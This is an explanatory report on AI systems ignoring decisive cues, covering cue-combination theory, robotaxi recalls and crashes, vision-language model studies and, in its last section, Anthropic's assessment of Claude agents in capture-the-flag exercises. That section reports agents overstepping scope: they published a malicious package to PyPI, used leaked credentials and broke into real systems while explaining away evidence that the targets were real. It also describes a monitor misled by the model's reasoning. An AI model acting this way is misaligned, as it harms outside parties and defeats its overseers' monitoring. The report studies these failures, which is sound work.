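# When AI systems ignore decisive signals from another sense or domain: the evidence and what it says about behaviour in unfamiliar situations

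## What it means to ignore a decisive cue

An AI system ignores a decisive cue when it receives information that should settle what to do and acts as if the information were absent. Researchers and accident investigators have documented this failure in driverless cars, robots, medical imaging software and language models. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the American robotaxi company Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes recent examples. On April 19, 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix five times. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

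A cue is a piece of information in a system's input that bears on what the system should conclude or do, such as the colour of a traffic light, a word in an instruction or a shadow on a scan. A decisive cue, read correctly, settles the right answer or action whatever the other cues suggest. For example, a car should not take a ramp that a valid sign marks as closed, even if the road is clear and the map shows the ramp as usable. Reading the sign correctly includes recognising whether it still applies, since a road crew may have forgotten to remove it. Whether a cue is decisive depends on the task, so a decisive cue can still have no effect on a particular system.

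Cues arrive through modalities, kinds of input such as images, text, sound, touch or lidar (distance measurement by laser). A system's domain is the range of situations and subject matter that its developers trained or designed it for. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, and this can be true of a single input or of the way several combine. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, defines a combination as "compositionally" out-of-distribution if each of its parts occurs somewhere in the training data but the combination never does. *FilterRAG* (2025) points out that for models that take both pictures and text, the picture, the text or the pairing may be unfamiliar.

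In a cue conflict, two cues support different answers or actions. Each cue may be ordinary on its own, so the combination matters most. For example, scans that show a collapsed lung and notes that report healthy lungs are both routine in a hospital, but a model's training data may never have included the two together.

### How an ideal observer combines cues

To call a response to conflicting cues a failure, one needs some account of a good response. Perception researchers use the ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that makes the best possible estimate from noisy evidence. Suppose that several cues each give an estimate of the same quantity, and that their errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* sets out these assumptions and defines a cue's reliability as the inverse of its variance,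 so that a cue with widely scattered errors has low reliability. The best estimate is then an average in which each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of cue i, and the sum runs over all the cues. This is reliability weighting.

Suppose a robot has to judge its distance from a wall. Its camera gives 10 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and its lidar gives 12 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The variances are 4 and 1, so the reliabilities are 0.25 and 1, which add up to 1.25. The camera gets a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the lidar 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 metres. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of the lidar alone, so including the less reliable camera makes the estimate more precise. Ernst (2006) adds that keeping both cues is useful because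 one can stand in when the other is missing or degraded.

If the lidar's standard deviation falls to 10 centimetres, its reliability rises to 100 and its weight to about 0.998. The camera could then be wrong by several metres without moving the estimate by more than a centimetre or two. A decisive cue is the limiting case, where the weight is close to 1, so an observer that weights cues by reliability needs no special rule to follow it.

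Many decisions are choices between answers rather than estimates of a quantity, and in these the cues are weighted implicitly. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the ideal rule as a sum, in which the log-odds of one answer over another equal the evidence from the text, plus the evidence from the image, plus any prior preference. An unreliable cue has little influence because it adds only a small number. Suppose the look of the road favours "open" by 20 to 1 and a legible sign favours "closed" by 1,000 to 1. If the cues are independent and there is no prior preference, the combined odds are 50 to 1 for "closed".

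People come fairly close to this standard. In the classic demonstration, an experiment on sight and touch by Ernst and Banks (2002), four observers judged the height of a raised bar that they saw in a mirror and felt with a hidden thumb and index finger. The bar was simulated, so the experimenters could set its seen and felt heights separately. They first tested each sense alone by asking which of two bars was taller. By touch, observers needed a difference of about 8.5% of the 55-millimetre average height to choose correctly most of the time. By sight, they needed 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one, made by scrambling the depth of the dots that formed the picture. From these thresholds, the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

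The observers then judged the height of bars by both sight and touch. The seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres, but none of the observers noticed. As the noise increased, the perceived height shifted from the seen height towards the felt one, by about as much as the formula predicts. Their judgments were also more precise than with either sense alone. Because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, the weights must have adjusted within the one second that each bar was present.

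The result reinterprets an older finding that psychologists had named "visual capture". When people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that makes it seem rectangular, they perceive a rectangle. Ernst and Banks attribute this to the weighting rule, which strongly favours vision when it is much more precise than touch. When they made the image noisy enough, they observed something close to capture by touch. People can therefore have good reason to rely almost entirely on one modality. By contrast, modality dominance, the fault that concerns AI researchers, means following one modality while neglecting another that carries usable information.

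Later studies found that people don't always combine their senses as maximum likelihood estimation predicts. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) ran a preregistered replication with 36 people who located sights and sounds. Combining the two made their estimates as precise as the theory predicts, but they gave vision more weight than the theory prescribes. In *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019) found a smaller gain in precision than the theory predicts. Human perception is therefore an imperfect standard for machines, though both can still be measured against the theory.

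### When cues have different causes

Reliability weighting assumes that the cues concern the same thing. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) illustrate why this matters with the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. If a bird caused both, combining the cues improves the hunter's aim. If the wind moved the branch, combining them shifts the aim away from the bird, and measuring each cue more precisely doesn't correct the error. The hunter has to decide whether the cues have the same cause before deciding how much to trust each one.

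Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built an ideal observer that handles both questions at once. It computes one estimate on the assumption of a common cause, using reliability weighting, and another on the assumption of separate causes, using only the relevant sense. It then mixes them:

estimate = p × (estimate if the cause is shared) + (1 − p) × (estimate if the causes are separate)

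The quantity p is the probability that a sight and a sound have a common cause, given what the observer saw and heard. It starts from a prior expectation that the two belong together and falls as the gap between them grows too large for noise to explain.

To test the causal model, Körding and colleagues gave nineteen people brief flashes and bursts of noise at five positions, spread over 20 degrees, and asked where each came from. The flash influenced where people heard the sound, but less so the farther apart the two were. The fitted model put the typical error at 2.14 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing. With errors that unequal, an observer who always fused the cues would give vision a weight of about 0.95 and place almost every sound on top of the flash. The causal model accounted for 97% of the variation in responses, and a model that always fused the cues accounted for much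 less.

The prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28. With the fitted values, the model's equations give a probability of about 0.39 that flash and sound share a cause when both register straight ahead, and about 0.08 when they register 10 degrees to either side. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes the same gradual change across behavioural studies, with partial integration at intermediate distances. Liu and colleagues, who tested fifteen people on 3,000 trials each, keep the causal framework but reject two of its usual simplifying assumptions, that sensory noise is constant across space and that expectations about location follow a simple bell curve.

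AI systems are sometimes right to discard a cue. A car should disregard a closure sign that applies to another ramp, but it should not disregard a sign for its own ramp just because a clear road always predicted an open ramp in training. Xie and Alanwar (2026) draw this contrast in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* On their reading, people weight a sense by its current reliability and by whether it shares a source with the others, whereas networks that take several modalities tend to favour whichever one best predicted the answers in training.

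### Four places where a cue can be lost

Several steps lie between an event in the world and a system's action, and a cue can be lost at any of them. The table shows four ways this can happen, using the invented example of a person shouting "stop" at a warehouse robot.

| Where the cue is lost | Invented example | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | The robot has no microphone. | The sensors |
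| Sensed but not represented | The microphone records the shout, but the software encodes it exactly as it encodes machine noise. | The encoding of the input |
| Represented but outweighed | The encoding distinguishes "stop" from noise, but a camera image of a clear aisle has more influence on the wheels. | The weighting of cues |
| Recognised but overridden | The robot classifies the shout as an order to stop, and a rule against blocking the aisle keeps it moving. | The ranking of goals and rules |

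If no sensor picked up a cue, the system did not, strictly speaking, ignore it. This case still belongs in the scheme because the behaviour looks the same to an observer, and an investigator has to rule it out before attributing the failure to a later stage of processing.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model failed to represent a cue or represented it but did not use it, and much recent research tries to distinguish the two. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their example is a model that answers "green" when asked about a red traffic light. To find out whether a model had encoded the right answer in such cases, they trained a probe, a small classifier that detects evidence for the correct answer in the model's internal activity. They tested it on questions about the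 colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 images. They estimated that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

A probe may find information that the model cannot use, so the researchers also increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. The result supports the distinction reasonably well, though it comes from two fairly small models and simple attributes. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that a model may simply favour certain answers regardless of the question. If correcting for that bias closes the gap, the gap was not a sign of a deeper failure to use the evidence.

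*VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a probe. A model transcribed the text in an image and then answered questions about it. Where it had recognised the evidence, it scored 66.4 when working from its own transcript and 55.7 when working from the image. The gap ranged from 7.1 to 14.0 points across the instruction-tuned models in the study. Misreading cannot explain this gap, because the transcripts were good enough to answer from.

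"Outweighed" therefore has to cover both cases where another cue has more influence and cases where the cue is present but carries almost no weight. A cue is overridden when the system draws the right conclusion from it but something else determines the action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on because the software determined that the cars might be in the way.

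In real cases, it is not always clear why a system ignored a cue. In the freeway recall, Waymo blames the Bay Area incidents on wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which leaves open whether the software overrode the cue or never represented it. Another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The slowing shows that the detection affected the driving decision, but not why it didn't make the cars stop.

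### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident investigations show that the failure happens outside the laboratory and what harm it causes. Investigators with access to a system's logs can sometimes identify the rule that overrode a cue. But investigations start from events that someone noticed, and they often depend on the manufacturer's own account. Replaying an incident many times with one detail changed gives better evidence of the cause, at least for that system and scenario.

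An ablation removes or blanks one input and measures what changes. If nothing changes, the output did not depend on that input, but this is only weak evidence that the output is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and found that the output of six vision-language models barely changed on 40% to 97% of items, depending on the model and the test. On 83 such items, a probe of each model's vision encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, yet the model's top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the items. Many of the unchanged answers were correct, and on one test a model made fewer errors on the items where it was least sensitive to the blur than on those where it was most sensitive. The rest of the image, or general knowledge, can be enough to answer a question. Ablations are most informative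 when the missing input was the only legitimate source of the answer.

Unlike ablations, conflict experiments show which of two cues prevailed, because each cue supports a different answer. They do not by themselves show why it prevailed. Barua and colleagues point out that a model may follow a passage of text because the passage offers stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight, and its answer would be the same in either case. Separating the two explanations requires measuring how far each cue moves the model when it appears alone. After correcting for this, they found that a model can side with the text even while giving more weight to visual evidence.

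Theory can explain why training would leave a usable cue unlearned and predict when that should happen, but only for systems that meet its assumptions, and those systems are usually simpler than any in use. Comparisons across model sizes test whether the problem fades as models grow, but larger models often also differ in training data and methods, so size may not explain a trend or the lack of one. In Zhang's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was at least as likely to ignore the blurred region as the 7-billion-parameter version.

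## Investigations of driverless vehicle and robot accidents

### Why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and extends a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, from its side. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end, though many states exempt traffic on the far side of a divided road. The signals are decisive because drivers may not pass even if the road is empty or the drivers behind are impatient.

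On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, describes how the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, turned left and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local television station aired video that September of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 because of a media report. It had one incident on file at the time and no reports from Waymo, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened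 before.

Waymo explained the behaviour in its December 10 report to NHTSA for recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The cars' software has features that stop them from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify it as impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove off to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

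These features existed before the fault, which appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025. The release went into broad use in mid-September and changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a priority vehicle when it had stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't describe the predictions themselves, but the new method may have predicted too often that the bus would pull away.

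In the four-place scheme, the cars sensed and recognised the signals, and a rule then overrode them. The cars stopped or slowed for the bus, which is evidence that they recognised the signals, and Waymo's account agrees. Sharper cameras or a better bus detector would not have helped, because identifying the vehicle as a school bus also triggered the rule about priority vehicles. The unfamiliar input in this case came from inside the system, when an existing rule began to receive different predictions from another part of the software. Nothing about the street was unusual.

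Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The company decided on October 30 to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule and installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The fix stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all for events between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. When it announced the recall in December, it said the update had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school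 bus passing*).

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. This time, a person was involved in the decision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

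At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance workers, who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it did the same.

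On this account, the failure differs from the one in the recall. The car had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and query a remote worker, whose false answer then outweighed the lights in front of the car. The remote worker is another source of information for the car and can be wrong like any other. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered "No".

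An ideal observer could have made the same mistake about the signals. Suppose the car's own perception favoured "active" by 10 to 1, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. A "No" then favours "off" by 99 to 1, so the combined odds are about 10 to 1 that the signals are off. There is still roughly one chance in eleven that children are crossing. Waiting takes a minute or so, and passing could kill a child, so the car should stay where it is even though the answer is probably right. A system that simply obeys the worker does not weigh these consequences.

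It isn't known whether Waymo's software weighs a worker's answer against its own perception or just follows it. NHTSA had raised a similar question a month earlier. In a letter of December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may proceed.

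### Incidents after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo said every affected car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one where a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more.

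Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Bot Mutiny notes that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. After a query, NHTSA can seek a new or wider recall.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks, and the query came almost a year after the fix was completed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars passed one bus a week during the nine weeks before the fix and one every two weeks during 36 school weeks after it. There would be 9 incidents before the fix and 18 after, so two-thirds would come after a fix that had halved the rate. Growth in miles driven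 would raise that share further.

Waymo's reply changes this calculation, only partly in the company's favour. If the incidents stopped by March, the later ones fell within about twelve school weeks over the winter. With nine weeks before the fix and about twelve after it, most incidents would fall after the fix even if the rate hadn't changed. In that case, whatever solved the problem probably came later than November. But citations don't capture every incident. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on September 22, 2025, led to no citation; the company found it through its own monitoring.

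The fix may also have worked as Waymo designed it. It changed the ranking of two rules, which would not stop a car from passing a bus when a remote worker had misread the signals. A system can lose the same cue at several points, and repairing one does not fix the others.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concern cues that had too little effect on the cars' driving, or none. On April 20, an empty car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through but continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, warns that a car entering a flooded road can lose control.

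Slowing down looks like a compromise between two readings of the scene. Averaging works for estimating a distance, but not for choosing whether to drive on or stop. Entering slowly is right only if the water is shallow, because the car must not enter deep water at all. A separate rule, such as one against stopping on a fast road, may instead have kept the car moving.

Waymo first restricted where and when the cars could drive. From the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions narrowed the conditions the cars drove in but did not change how they used the cue, so a car that met an unexpected flood might behave as before. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA wrote its letter on May 11.

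Waymo's recall for freeway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. The report filed with NHTSA describes 13 events on three dates. In the six Phoenix events, on April 11 and 19, the cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs, which places the loss at the second place in the scheme, between sensing and representation. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. For the seven Bay Area events on May 18, Waymo could not determine whether the cars had failed to recognise the zone or had ranked the hazards wrongly. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) adds that a car might continue "at speed" after entering a zone.

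The June software update addressed both explanations. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

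On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The improvement would not have applied to the car on Interstate 280 if it had not detected a possible construction zone.

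California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways starting November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the events of May 18 (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also limited freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

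The November events are stronger evidence than the school bus figures of an incomplete repair, because three cars entered closed freeway lanes after an update meant to prevent this. We can't tell from these events whether the update made such entries less frequent, or whether the three cars missed the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. They are still a reason for regulators to keep monitoring a system after a fix.

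### Earlier crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

Two older crashes did much more harm, and investigators reconstructed them in more detail. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did moment by moment.

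The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left ample time to brake. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, and it switched between the two several times before finally classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from its previously recorded positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Without them, it often treated the object as stationary.

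Herzberg's steady movement across the road was the decisive cue, because anything moving that way, whether a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, would cross the car's path. The sensors detected each of her positions, but the software kept erasing the series of positions it needed to represent her movement.

About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay emergency manoeuvres by one second because its engineers worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to let the system check the danger or the safety driver take over, but the driver was looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The crash involved two of the failures in the scheme, since the software first failed to represent her movement and a rule then delayed its response to the danger it had detected. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable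 cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It changed the software to keep an object's motion history when the object was reclassified, and it removed the one-second delay. It also stopped disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. When Uber's engineers ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact, early enough to brake. Few accident investigations include a test of this kind, but this one covered only the scene that the engineers had most reason to get right.

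The second crash happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors had hired, published its findings in January 2024 along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, but would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the collision correctly. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected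 her legs briefly but didn't classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

In the school bus recall, the software read the signals correctly but then followed the wrong rule. At Cruise, the software followed a reasonable rule for a minor side collision, but it had misread the collision and had no record of the person under the car. In both cases, an onlooker would see the car stop as it should and then move off when it should not.

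Several of these failures involved rules that make sense in ordinary traffic. Uber's delay prevented needless emergency braking, Cruise's manoeuvre cleared the lane after minor collisions, and Waymo's rule kept its cars out of the way of buses. The cars carried out manoeuvres that would have been right in more common situations, and none behaved erratically or froze. This gives some reason to expect that a system in unfamiliar conditions will act smoothly but wrongly, so an observer may notice nothing until it is too late.

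California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What accident reports leave out

The failures investigators hear about depend partly on who is recording them. Austin's total comes from a school district that documented and reported violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras could have as many violations and not know about them, so differences between cities may reflect which buses have cameras more than how the cars behave. Failures that are easy to see are also overrepresented, because a car that ignores a cue but happens to do the right thing leaves no victim, video or citation.

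Few public investigations of accidents involving other kinds of robot identify a signal that the robot didn't use. For these robots, better evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers change the robot's instruction or surroundings.

The number of incidents means little without knowing how often the vehicles faced the same situation. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Nineteen violations would be alarming in 200 encounters and much less so in 200,000. Miles driven are a poor substitute for this count, because most miles include no school bus. The events are also not independent, because Waymo's cars run the same software and one fault can affect several cars in the same place on the same day, as may have happened with the seven cars on May 18. The 13 construction-zone events might come from only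 a few distinct failures.

In the document that opened the recall query, NHTSA marked both the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. The public figures cover different things. Waymo's recall report gives 12 citations related to one software fault, the Austin district documented 19 violations from any cause, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the same district. Outsiders therefore can't use these figures to work out whether the rate of incidents fell after November 2025.

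Investigators often rely on manufacturers' accounts, which can be incomplete. The field for the cause is blank on all three Waymo recall forms. Waymo explains the school bus fault elsewhere on the form, but it gives no cause for the flood event. Companies may also omit the most important facts. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees showed regulators video of the San Francisco crash without pointing out that the car had dragged the woman, and that a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to settle NHTSA's finding that its crash reports had omitted the dragging.

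Human drivers ignore the same cues. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and only one of them was Waymo's. The Waymo car was the first to stop, and it stayed until a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures. The Waymo car had no right to pass, whatever the others did. But the other five vehicles show that a report of a machine ignoring a decisive cue doesn't establish that a human driver would have obeyed it.

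## Incident reports and replays of language-model agents

A language-model agent's history is mostly a file of text, so investigators can often rerun an incident with one detail changed, which they can rarely do with a road accident. They can cut the file off just before a bad decision, edit what the model had read, and let it continue from there many times.

An agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. A person gives it a task, and the model writes an action, such as a command or a mouse click. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then writes its next action. Some results are images, such as screenshots, but many are text, such as command outputs, web pages, files and error messages. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this "chain of thought" can be kept in the history along with the actions and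 results. When the history grows too long, a summary replaces it and the model continues from there.

For an agent, a decisive cue may be a single line in a tool's output. It competes with the user's instruction, thousands of other lines and the model's own earlier conclusions. The agent has usually received the cue word for word, so the cause is rarely a sensor fault and more likely one of the other three failures in the four-place scheme: the agent missed what the line implied, discounted it, or understood it but didn't change what it was doing.

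Replays can help distinguish these explanations. A model that missed a cue because it can't interpret it should also fail to recognise the cue when shown it alone. A model that discounts a cue should recognise it alone but explain it away during the task, and it should change course once the evidence is unambiguous. If a model understands the cue and acts anyway, it will still take the same action when the evidence is stronger, although what it writes will change.

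### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which versions of Claude, its language model, broke into other people's computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and Anthropic found that Claude "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" of this. As with the remote worker's "No" in Austin, the false statement about internet access came from a source that the system had good reason to trust.

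In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it had reached the real internet. It found many real web domains and ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, and then concluded that it was probably on a simulated internet. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as part of the simulation. CyberScoop reports that the model also took a system date in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although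 the date was correct.

To test whether the model could recognise this evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the incoming evidence as real in only 1% of cases. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the output was real.

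The comparison is not entirely fair to the model, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. A reasoner who trusts the prompt should need more evidence, but enough evidence should still overcome that trust. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each clue is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent clues would then make the real internet about twice as likely as a simulation. The model could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that the simulation was complete enough to produce all the same clues, but a replica of the whole internet is far less plausible than a small simulated network.

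Anthropic then replayed the run from two early points, adding signs to the tool outputs that the systems were real or fake. In replays from just before the model committed to the upload, signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against the original target stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a blunter statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

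The results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 missed the cue. It discounted most of the evidence, and when it admitted some doubt, it usually carried on. A careful agent would stop well before it was certain the target was real, just as a car should wait at a school bus even if the signals are probably off. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some risk of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it reverted to certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them.

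The model seems to have continued partly because it was already in the middle of working. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's internal activity disagreed with its text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, its internal activity included a signal that the environment was real. The tool used to read these signals can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

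These findings changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported at the time that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

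The same reasoning can mislead software that monitors agents. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the inputs and actions, it flagged about half.

### Three other incidents, three different failures

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target, a machine that the exercise shut down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the internet and tested at length whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica and broke into a neighbouring system. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from the testing period as signs of a real system. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 66% of it to be signs of a real system.

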